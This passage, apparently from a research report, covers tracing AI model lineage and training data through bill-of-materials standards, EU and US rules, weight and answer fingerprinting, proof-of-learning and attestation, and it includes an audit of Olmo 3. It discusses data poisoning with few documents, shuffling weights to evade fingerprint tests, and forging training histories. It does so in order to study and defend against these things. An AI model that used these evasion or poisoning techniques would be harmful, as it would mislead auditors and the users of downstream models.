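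If B's maker ran the fine-tuning on a level 3 service, the record could name C and M by their hashes, and the maker couldn't have swapped in other inputs and edited the record afterward. This is much stronger evidence than B's model card, but it is only useful to readers who trust the build service. Researchers have proposed proofs of training that would depend less on such trust. Even at level 3, the service only has to make a best effort to list the inputs, so the list might omit an extra dataset that the training script fetched from the web.

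SLSA's levels are also deliberately not transitive. The project's FAQ explains that a level describes a single build and sets no requirements for its components, because otherwise nobody could reach a high level until all their suppliers had. This is a sensible way to encourage adoption, but it means the firm using E could have a level 3 record for the last step and no record for the other four.

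### Government guidance on bills of materials for AI

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published their first joint guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements in seven clusters, covering the record itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says that parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act are or will be binding.

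The guidance covers most of the invented chain. Under it, a model's description should include its lineage, and the examples include predecessor models used for fine-tuning or distillation. These would include a teacher like A if the same developer did the distilling. The guidance also lists hashes for models and datasets. Anyone without access to a model's file should mark its hash as unknown instead of leaving it out.

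It is less helpful for datasets. For synthetic data, the record should give "the methods used to create it", and a maker could satisfy this by naming A or by writing "generated with a language model". The element for a dataset's dependencies is unclear. Its description calls for a list of the software used to create and maintain the dataset, and also says the element should show whether the dataset is "largely derived from another dataset", but the examples are all tools, such as those for labeling and filtering.

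The word "largely" could do real damage here, because a rule that records only the main source will tend to omit minor sources through which poison can enter. In the dilution example, S made up 10% of M, so nobody would describe M as largely derived from S. Yet in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, however small their share of the training text.

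CISA's guide to bills of materials for all software followed in July. It includes a good rule that authors should say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. It also calls for every component to be listed, including components of components, however small or deeply nested. In principle, this is the end-to-end record the firm needs.

However, CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of the other. A, S and M don't meet this definition, because they were used only during training and E runs without them. The guide also says that authors may leave out files that aren't code, and datasets are not code. An author could follow both rules and list none of the training data. The guide leaves any extra elements for AI out of its scope and refers readers to the G7 list, so this gap isn't really an oversight.

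CISA wants recipients of a bill of materials to be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't listed. This is reasonable for a software library. But a firm that applied the same reasoning to a poisoned dataset S would conclude that E was unaffected if S wasn't in E's bill of materials, even though S might have been left out only because it isn't code.

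### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires disclosure of where a model's training data came from. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open model, has had to publish a summary of the model's training content. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

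The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary requires much less detail than a bill of materials. Providers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the data from public datasets for a given type of content, such as text, but can describe smaller ones in general terms. They must also list the web domains from which they collected the most data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether a developer used their work. A threshold is defensible for that purpose, but less so for tracing contamination, for the same reason as the word "largely".

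Synthetic data has its own heading, under which the provider must state whether it trained on AI-generated data, name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data, and describe any other models used to produce it, including the provider's own. This is the clearest requirement to name a teacher model, but it covers only data that the provider generated or had someone generate on its behalf. In the invented chain, B's maker downloaded M, which already contained S. M would presumably be listed under public datasets, and A might not appear in the summary.

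B's maker would probably not have to write a summary anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

F_mod > F_orig / 3

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. If C has 7 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, F_orig is about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. If M consists of a million records of 1,000 tokens each, fine-tuning all of C's weights on it once takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-thousandth of F_orig. B's maker would need to fine-tune on more than 3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Averaging or rounding weights takes almost no compute, so the makers of D and E are even further below it.

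A modifier who can't find out how much computing went into the original model uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, about 800 times what B's maker used, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model that the law classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission expected few modifiers to qualify at first.

A modifier who does qualify has to summarize only the new training data and refer to the original model for the rest. This is a sensible division of labor and would create a chain of linked summaries, if the middle of the chain were not exempt. As things stand, the law produces a public document about C and usually none about B, D or E. (A separate rule makes someone the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, if they substantially modify it.)

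From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. The firm's product could therefore comply with a list that includes E but not what E was built from.

The US federal government relies on its buying power. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget lets agencies write contracts that require a current bill of materials on request. Agencies don't have to use these terms.

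### Adoption and accuracy

Interest in these standards is well documented, but there is very little evidence of how well people use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes accelerating discussion of AI bills of materials among standards bodies, government agencies and companies that sell supply chain tools. There appears to be no published audit of how many public models have an SPDX or CycloneDX record, or of how many of those records name the right parents.

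TechInformed cites a 2023 study that ran six programs for generating bills of materials on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the programs could produce different lists of dependencies for the same project. The study was small and the programs have changed since, but the problem may be harder for models, because model weights don't declare what they were built from, while a Java project declares most of its dependencies in files that a program can read.

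New tools are making AI records easier to produce. Pitloom, which SPDX announced in October 2026, extracts metadata from common model formats and writes an SPDX record. If E's file doesn't mention M, the record won't include it. Bennet describes another tool that collects information from model pages, code repositories and user guides and flags conflicts, for example over licenses. This should catch some mistakes, but not an omission that all the sources share. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards shrink from parent to child, which suggests that such omissions are common.

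Croissant is probably the most widely used of these standards, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML automatically generate basic Croissant files for the datasets they host. The Open Data Institute lists Common Crawl among the new adopters of version 1.1, which is encouraging because so much training text comes from its crawls. Automatically generated files can cover a dataset's columns and formats, but they include what it derives from only if a person has entered that somewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many files use "wasDerivedFrom".

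The best-known figures on the Data and Trust Alliance standards come from IBM, a member, which reported that using them cut the time needed to clear datasets for use by more than half. That result measures convenience for one company and doesn't show whether the records were correct.

Signing is the one practice that outsiders have measured on a model hub. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found signatures on only a tiny share of Hugging Face models. Its data is older than OpenSSF's tool, so it can't show whether the tool has helped. NVIDIA has since begun signing the models it publishes in its own catalog. The study also found that registries' rules affected signing far more than news of attacks did. Maven Central, which requires signatures on Java packages, had by far the highest rate. If the same holds for lineage, better formats will make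 little difference until a hub requires them.

Partial adoption helps less than one might expect, because the firm needs every link to follow the whole trail. If each of the five makers between E and A independently had a 90% chance of recording the right link, the firm could do so only 59% of the time.

The EU summaries are public, so anyone can count them, but outsiders could compare them with the data providers actually used only for the few models whose training data is open. No published audit appears to have made this comparison. An audit of datasets would be more practical. Someone could repeat Huang and colleagues' text comparison for a sample of datasets and count how many of the sources appear in their Croissant files.

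## Methods for checking a claimed parent or training record

Lineage records are hard to audit without something to compare them with. Auditors can check a claimed parent by comparing it with the model itself, because training leaves traces that rarely disappear by accident. They can also check a claimed dataset or training run, but most of these checks need much more cooperation from the developer.

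Some methods described as lineage tracing rely on what the uploader wrote, so they don't independently check it. Podstawski found that reading a model's card nearly matched the best lineage-tracing method on HuggingBench, so a high score there doesn't show that a method could catch a false card. The same goes for Ajibode and colleagues' program for predicting missing licenses.

### A test of two models' weights, step by step

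Two models trained from scratch with different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights in corresponding positions, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, so the child keeps much detail that would not recur by chance.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. The test uses hidden units, the small calculations that make up a layer. Their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. If two models are unrelated, there is therefore no particular reason for unit 5 of one to resemble unit 5 of the other.

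Take a toy layer with five units. The checker, who needs both models' weights, compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose units 1, 2 and 5 pair with their counterparts, but 3 pairs with 4 and 4 with 3. The checker measures how well this order agrees with the original, using Spearman's rank correlation:

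r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. Two units are each off by one place, so Σd² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

If the models are unrelated and training treated all units alike, each of the 120 possible orders is equally likely. Only five of them, the original order and the four that swap one pair of neighbors, give a correlation of at least 0.9. The p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, is therefore 5/120, or about 0.042.

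That is weak evidence, but the checker can repeat the test on other layers. If a second layer gives the same result, the product of the two p-values is q = 0.00174, and Fisher's method for combining them gives

p = q × (1 − ln q) ≈ 0.013

Real layers have thousands of units, and the models in the main experiment had 32 layers. For related models, the combined p-value was too small for the software to represent.

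Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that share an architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2's own training used. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. When they trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test did not mistake them for related models.

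### Disguise and pruning

Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, without making the model worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and both sets apparently have to be shuffled in the same way for the model to keep working. The checker pairs the units twice, once using each set, and tests whether the two pairings agree.

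This version also caught every related pair. It still worked when the team replaced any one of a fine-tuned model's 32 blocks with a new block trained from scratch to imitate it. It can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept. However, the result is no longer proven to be a p-value; it only behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs.

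*Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, instead uses singular values, numbers that summarize a matrix and stay the same if someone shuffles or rotates it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite newer attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, so no method of this kind should be considered safe against a determined evader.

Even a perfect result on Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't show which of two models is the parent, or whether they are instead siblings with a common ancestor. Like other tests of weights, the test also doesn't detect distillation.

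### modelDNA

Comparing full weights is slow on a hub with millions of models. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, released in July 2026, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of a given shape, so it can compare the samples directly. The user needs access to the model's files but not a graphics card, and a scan takes about two minutes.

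The tool compares a model with 37 base models using four kinds of evidence: how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, the short lists of numbers that rescale each layer's signals, the similarity of sampled weights, and singular values. It then gives a probability of descent. It reports a match only if that probability is 0.9 or above, and it can also return an inconclusive result.

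Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on models whose makers had documented their parents. It picked the right parent for all 13 models they scored, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached the threshold. With a sample that small, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. Even a rate of 1% could mean tens of thousands of false matches across the whole hub.

Quantization usually doesn't prevent the tool from matching a model to its original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model. But rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool can't always distinguish a quantized copy from a quantized fine-tune. A scan of Mir2k's malicious file might confirm that it came from Alibaba's Qwen without showing whether huihui-ai's version came in between.

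modelDNA fails to identify a model's parent when layers have been added. SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA reported no match for it. The tool also reported the difference in layers, which is important because someone who read only "no match" might take SOLAR for an original model.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Averaging B and B′ gives D = ½B + ½B′. modelDNA works backward from D to the fractions. If D is a merge of models B₁, B₂ and so on, all fine-tuned from C, the tool looks for fractions α₁, α₂ and so on that satisfy

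D − C ≈ α₁(B₁ − C) + α₂(B₂ − C) + …

as closely as possible. Subtracting C is essential. The parents are nearly identical because most of their weights still come from C, so fitting the raw weights would give almost arbitrary fractions. The changes that each round of fine-tuning made are much easier to tell apart.

Monarch-7B's makers had published its recipe, which combined three parent models in fractions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered fractions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not certify the model as a merge because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

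The tool's user has to supply the candidate parents, and a bad list gives a misleading answer. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model and included older ancestors, the tool assigned 0.44 to a grandparent. The need to list the true parent would have limited the tool's use on the leaderboard merges of 2023, since some of the suspected parents were no longer on the hub.

### Comparing answers instead of weights

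Many models are available only through a company's website or programming interface, so a checker can't see their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test such models by sending them random prompts and recording the first word or piece of a word in each answer. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, since any competent model would give the same answer.

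The share of matching answers means little by itself, because unrelated models agree fairly often. The checker also measures how often the suspected child agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The test is positive only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. It used 3,000 prompts per model. More prompts revealed more relationships but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to flag models that were merely similar.

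The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls on their more varied set of models, over 90% of the parents identified by the test were wrong. A medical model, for instance, will seem close to any other medical model if all the controls are general models. The team did not test models altered to evade detection.

### Rebuilding a tree of fine-tuned models

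Agreement between two models' answers is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by using the log-likelihood of known answers, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to them. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's training examples, and models later fine-tuned from that one tend to inherit the gain.

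For two models f and m, the checker calculates the average gain from f to m on each task, then gives the pair a score:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains, and δ_min is the smallest, which is negative if m is worse than f at some task. Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on math, and the resulting math model is then fine-tuned on translation. From the math model to the translation model, only translation improves, say by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. From the base model to the translation model, math also improves, say by 0.4, so the score is 0.1. From the translation model back to the math model, translation gets worse and the score is −0.5. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

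The team built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the seven-model trees. With access to the weights, they recovered every link between models, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

For now, the method suits only small, well-documented model families. It assumes that no generation is missing, that the checker knows every fine-tuning task, and that nobody merged any models. It chooses each model's parent from the models it has, so if the real parent is missing, it will name another model, perhaps the grandparent. Deleted parents are common enough on Hugging Face for this to matter, and some intermediate models were never public. The main version also needs to know the original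 base model, though the team offers a way to estimate it.

### The order of the training text

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model descends from another model, C, based on the order of C's training text. Developers usually shuffle the text, and models remember later text slightly better. If the suspect model predicts the later parts of C's training text better than the earlier parts, it probably descends from C, because an unrelated model's predictions should not depend on C's random order.

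The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample can rule out chance. The team tested 41 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families, including some made by averaging weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general language ability, so hiding a model's origin this way would also make the model less capable.

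The checker needs C's training text in its original order, which few developers publish. A developer can run the test privately. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants outside confirmation could disclose the order of only part of the text, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The test can also work on text that a suspect model has produced, without access to the model. One version counts short phrases in that text that also occur in the training text, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens but requires retraining the end of C's run several times with the data in different orders. Most experiments with the second version used toy models with 3 million weights.

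### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which has several versions of some parts and uses only a few of them for each word.

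The group measured the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices at every layer, which gave four curves for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that the curves stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled. Zhang (2025) reports another piece of evidence, a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

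Huawei denied the accusation on July 5, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's claim that the team followed the relevant standards when it used other open-source code. That could explain the copyright line, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

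The correlation is suspicious, but it isn't proof. It compares curves with only one point per layer, and neighboring layers tend to be similar, so the points aren't fully independent evidence. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models. Those models share a developer and methods, so a high correlation alone can't distinguish copied weights from similar training. The usual range came from only twelve models, which is too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

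Later results suggest that the method is useful but fallible. Wizwand's *Model Fingerprinting on Model Fingerprinting Dataset All*, which collects published benchmark scores, lists it as detecting 75% of derived models at a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, testing all 66 pairs in a group of twelve unrelated models would have a roughly even chance of wrongly flagging at least one pair.

A better test was possible, because Huawei had published Pangu's weights. The version of Zhu and colleagues' test that allows for different designs compares individual units, which would give far more evidence than a few curves. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Their own tool adds three other signals, but its primary signal is the same set of curves, so it would not be entirely independent evidence.

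### Whether a model learned from a dataset

A membership test checks whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text better if they were trained on it, but some text is easy to predict anyway, and large models may train on each document only once. Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that most such tests barely beat guessing on pretraining data.

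Testing a whole dataset works better than testing a single text, because many weak signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines the results of several membership tests. The checker compares the suspect dataset with similar text that can't have been in the model's training data. If the two sets differ in date or style, that difference alone may make one more predictable to the model.

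The comparison text must also stay private. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that a developer could otherwise train on it too and erase the difference. In the invented chain, the maker of S would have had to hold back some of A's answers before publishing the rest. Few makers of public datasets plan to hold anything back, so the test is mostly useful to owners who kept unpublished material.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can also check a dataset record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, an open model that researchers often use to study training, lists a version of the data without duplicates as its training set. But the model's memory matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so the documentation was almost certainly wrong.

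If the training text is public, a checker can also search it. OLMoTrace, which AI2 released in 2025, usually takes seconds to find passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the trillions of tokens used to train AI2's OLMo models. A match shows that the passage was in the training text, but not that it caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear there in thousands of places.

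### Proof-of-learning

Comparing finished models can't show what else went into a training run, so the developer has to keep evidence of that during training. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and records the data and settings used between checkpoints. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

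Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because computer chips round numbers differently. The verifier must therefore allow for small differences, and attackers can exploit this. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, created a false history for a model they had not trained. They invented closely spaced checkpoints leading to its final weights, then altered the training data slightly so that training seemed to lead from each checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023), co-written by several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, described attacks that needed less computation and worked under more kinds of verification.

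In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the need to allow for differences between the developer's weights and the auditor's. The developer records certain rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different chip can get identical weights. The paper demonstrates this on models with up to 117 million weights. The auditor still has to see the data and repeat the training.

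Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and must commit to the random order of the data in advance, which makes it much harder to invent data afterward. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data the model has supposedly just seen. This takes far less compute than retraining. In experiments with small language models, the combined checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

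A small amount of poisoned data might still go undetected. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could all fall within one interval, and a verifier who repeats a random 1% of the intervals would have a 99% chance of missing it. So few documents would also barely affect an average over millions. Storage is another burden, since a thousand checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 14 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

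### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, so that others can detect any later substitution. The developer then proves that the stated training program turns the committed data into the committed weights. Unlike proof-of-learning, this method needs no allowance for rounding, because the proof covers an exact calculation.

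The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Checking the final proof took only about 130 milliseconds, however many steps it covered, so the developer does almost all of the computation.

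Fine-tuning is more practical to prove because it can involve far fewer steps and weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao et al., 2025) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, which appears to be the largest size so far. The method proves the training of a small adapter while the base model stays frozen. It could suit the link from C and M to B if B's maker used an adapter, but it wouldn't cover C's own pretraining.

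*ZKPROV* (Namazi and colleagues, 2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed. It needs less computation because it doesn't prove every training step, and takes under 3.3 seconds for models with up to 8 billion weights. This is fast enough for everyday use, but the assurance is weaker than a proof of the whole calculation.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or altering it. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. If the program also hashes its training data and the finished weights, the signed statement can link the program, data and weights. This is the kind of build record that SLSA describes, except that much of the trust otherwise placed in the build service is placed in the chip maker.

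Hardware attestation adds much less work than a zero-knowledge proof, but it can still slow training considerably when several chips train a model together. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that protected training on four graphics chips took 8 times as long as unprotected training on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. Most of the delay came from encrypting the data that the chips exchanged. NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt this traffic in hardware, which should reduce the delay considerably. No published attestation appears to cover the full pretraining of a large language model.

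Hardware attestation can also fail. *TEE.fail* (October 2025) reports extracting signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with those keys could forge attestations, including ones for work on NVIDIA's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine. This is less reassuring for a verifier than for someone who rents out a secure server, because the developer being checked may own the machine.

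### What each check establishes

None of these checks shows that a parent is clean. If C has a backdoor, a perfect match between B and C confirms only that B started with C's weights, and a proof of training on M can be valid even if M contains poisoned data.

| Check | What the checker needs | What a positive result establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | The models share ancestry | Usually not the direction; misses distillation |
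| modelDNA's merge analysis | Samples of weights and a list of candidates | The approximate share of each parent | Misleading if a parent is missing from the list |
| Comparison of answers | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and suitable controls | The suspect is unusually close to one model | Poor controls; untested against deliberate evasion |
| Fine-tuning tree | Log-likelihoods and examples of every task | The most likely parent within the set | Assumes no missing generation and no merges |
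| Training-order test | Ordered training text and the suspect's probabilities or answers | The suspect depends on a particular training run | Few developers publish the order |
| Dataset membership test | The dataset, similar unseen text and the model's probabilities | The model probably trained on the dataset | Needs a fair, private comparison set |
| Search of training text | The full training text | A passage was in the data | Not that it caused the answer |
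| Proof-of-learning or proof-of-training-data | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | The recorded history is plausible | Forgery and small omissions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The proof and public commitments | The stated calculation produced the weights | Cost; published proofs for large models cover only fine-tuning |
| Hardware attestation | A signed statement and trust in the chip maker | A particular program ran on particular inputs | Physical attacks on the chip |

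## Whether one party can verify a whole chain

Each of those checks covers one link, and somebody has to supply the evidence for it. A whole chain should be easiest to check when the model's makers have published almost everything. Olmo 3, from AI2's OLMo family, is about as good a candidate as any. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) promise access to every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency behind models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They largely keep that promise for AI2's own work, but there are gaps for what AI2 took from others.

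### An audit of Olmo 3

AI2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected, mostly synthetic data (a stage called midtraining), then on long documents, and finally post-trained them.

| Upstream item | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 104 snapshots | Download them and extract the text again | Who wrote each page, and why |
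| Filtered web text, 9.7 billion documents | Download, hash and search it; rerun the filters | Very little, given room for 36.5 terabytes |
| Scientific PDFs, 108 million documents | Download and search the extracted text | An exact repeat of AI2's crawl, since the web has changed |
| Filter classifiers | Download and rerun them, or train new ones | Training data of Google's Gemma 3, which screened the PDFs for personal information |
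| Midtraining and post-training datasets | Download, hash and search them; test one dataset's effect for about $1,400 | Why the teachers wrote what they wrote |
| Teachers with public weights | Download them and generate new answers | Their training data |
| Teachers without public weights | Pay to query them while their owners offer them | Their weights and training data |
| Olmo 3's weights and checkpoints | Hash them; repeat the training of the 32-billion-weight model for about $2.75 million | Probably an exact match |

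The web text is the easiest part to check. AI2 started with 252.6 billion documents, and an outsider with enough computers could repeat the filtering using AI2's published programs. For some snapshots, AI2 reused text that another project had already extracted, so a thorough auditor would go back to the original pages.

The filters deserve more suspicion than they usually get. AI2 scores each web page for quality with a small classifier, which it trained to favor pages that resemble four collections of answers and conversations. One of these is OpenHermes-2.5, in which Li and colleagues found 498 questions from the TheoremQA benchmark. The classifier doesn't copy any of that text into the training data, but AI2 uses its scores to decide which pages to discard and which to repeat, up to seven times for the best ones.

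This changes the calculation for poisoned documents, which assumed that each step keeps at most one copy of each document. Souly and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that repeated copies work as well as separate documents, but if they do, 36 poisoned pages in the top bracket would be enough to supply 250 documents.

Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the released mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during training, so a matching hash can't show that the uploaded data is exactly what the model learned from. The training-order test that exposed the wrong dataset label on a Pythia model could help check this.

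The $2.75 million covers 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. It excludes the extra reinforcement learning for the later Olmo 3.1 Think model, which took 21 days on 224 chips and would add about $226,000 at the same price. An auditor would also have to repeat several merges, since AI2 averaged two midtraining runs to make the larger model.

Testing one dataset is much cheaper. AI2 trains a model briefly on 5 billion tokens of the dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compares it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. At the speed AI2 reports for its smaller model, each run takes about 360 chip-hours, or $720. The comparison could reveal the dataset's effect on any behavior the auditor thinks to measure.

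Because AI2 had all the data, it could search the midtraining data for benchmark questions, and it found complete test or validation sets in datasets it had taken from others. Much of the contamination came from Flan and Nvidia's Nemotron. The first version of the search program missed questions from two reading tests, and the final version probably missed some paraphrases. AI2 also trained a comparison model on the uncleaned data. Contamination raised some scores, but the model trained without the leaked questions did better on GSM8K, even though that whole benchmark had leaked into the uncleaned data.

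### Where the open record ends

AI2 labels over 57 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens as synthetic. OpenAI's closed models wrote or rewrote at least 7.7 billion of these. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into quiz questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote solutions to math and programming problems. The public record of the chain ends at each of these OpenAI models, as it does at A in the invented chain.

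Other teachers have public weights but undisclosed training data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated many of the example answers for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Preference training then used 200,000 prompts, each with a better answer from Qwen3 32B and a worse one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. Outsiders can download these teachers and test them as much as they like, which is an advantage over GPT-4.1, but they would need a teacher's training data to learn why it behaves in a certain way.

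One teacher, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, is nearly an exception. It generated exercises about long documents, and AI2 published the model's training data too. However, its preference training used answers from a pool of other models, so the public record allows this branch to be traced back only one more generation.

AI2 did check for some unwanted traits, removing answers that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such filters can't rule out the kind of hidden preference that Draganov and colleagues studied, though that isn't evidence that Olmo 3 has one.

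UltraFeedback also supplied 32,778 of the preference prompts. AI2 screened the prompts against its own tests, but the tests listed for the finished chat models don't include TruthfulQA, so the screening may not have removed its questions. AI2 may have used the version of UltraFeedback that it cleaned in 2023. Anyone can settle this by searching the published data for TruthfulQA's 817 questions, a check that isn't possible with a closed teacher model's training data.

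### What each party can see

Insiders see more than an outside auditor, but each sees a different part of the chain.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own data, code, random numbers and training run | Its teachers' training data, and what others later do to its model |
| Dataset curator | Sources, prompts, answers and whatever the filters removed | The teacher's training data, and who trains on the dataset |
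| Hub | Public files, their history and the accounts behind them | Training runs, and whether a declared parent is the real one |
| Downstream developer | Its own fine-tuning and whatever its suppliers publish | Unpublished steps further up |
| Outside evaluator | Public files and a model's answers, plus internal records where a company agrees | Records of companies that haven't agreed |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Steps below the legal thresholds or outside its territory |

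Evaluators have recently gained better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

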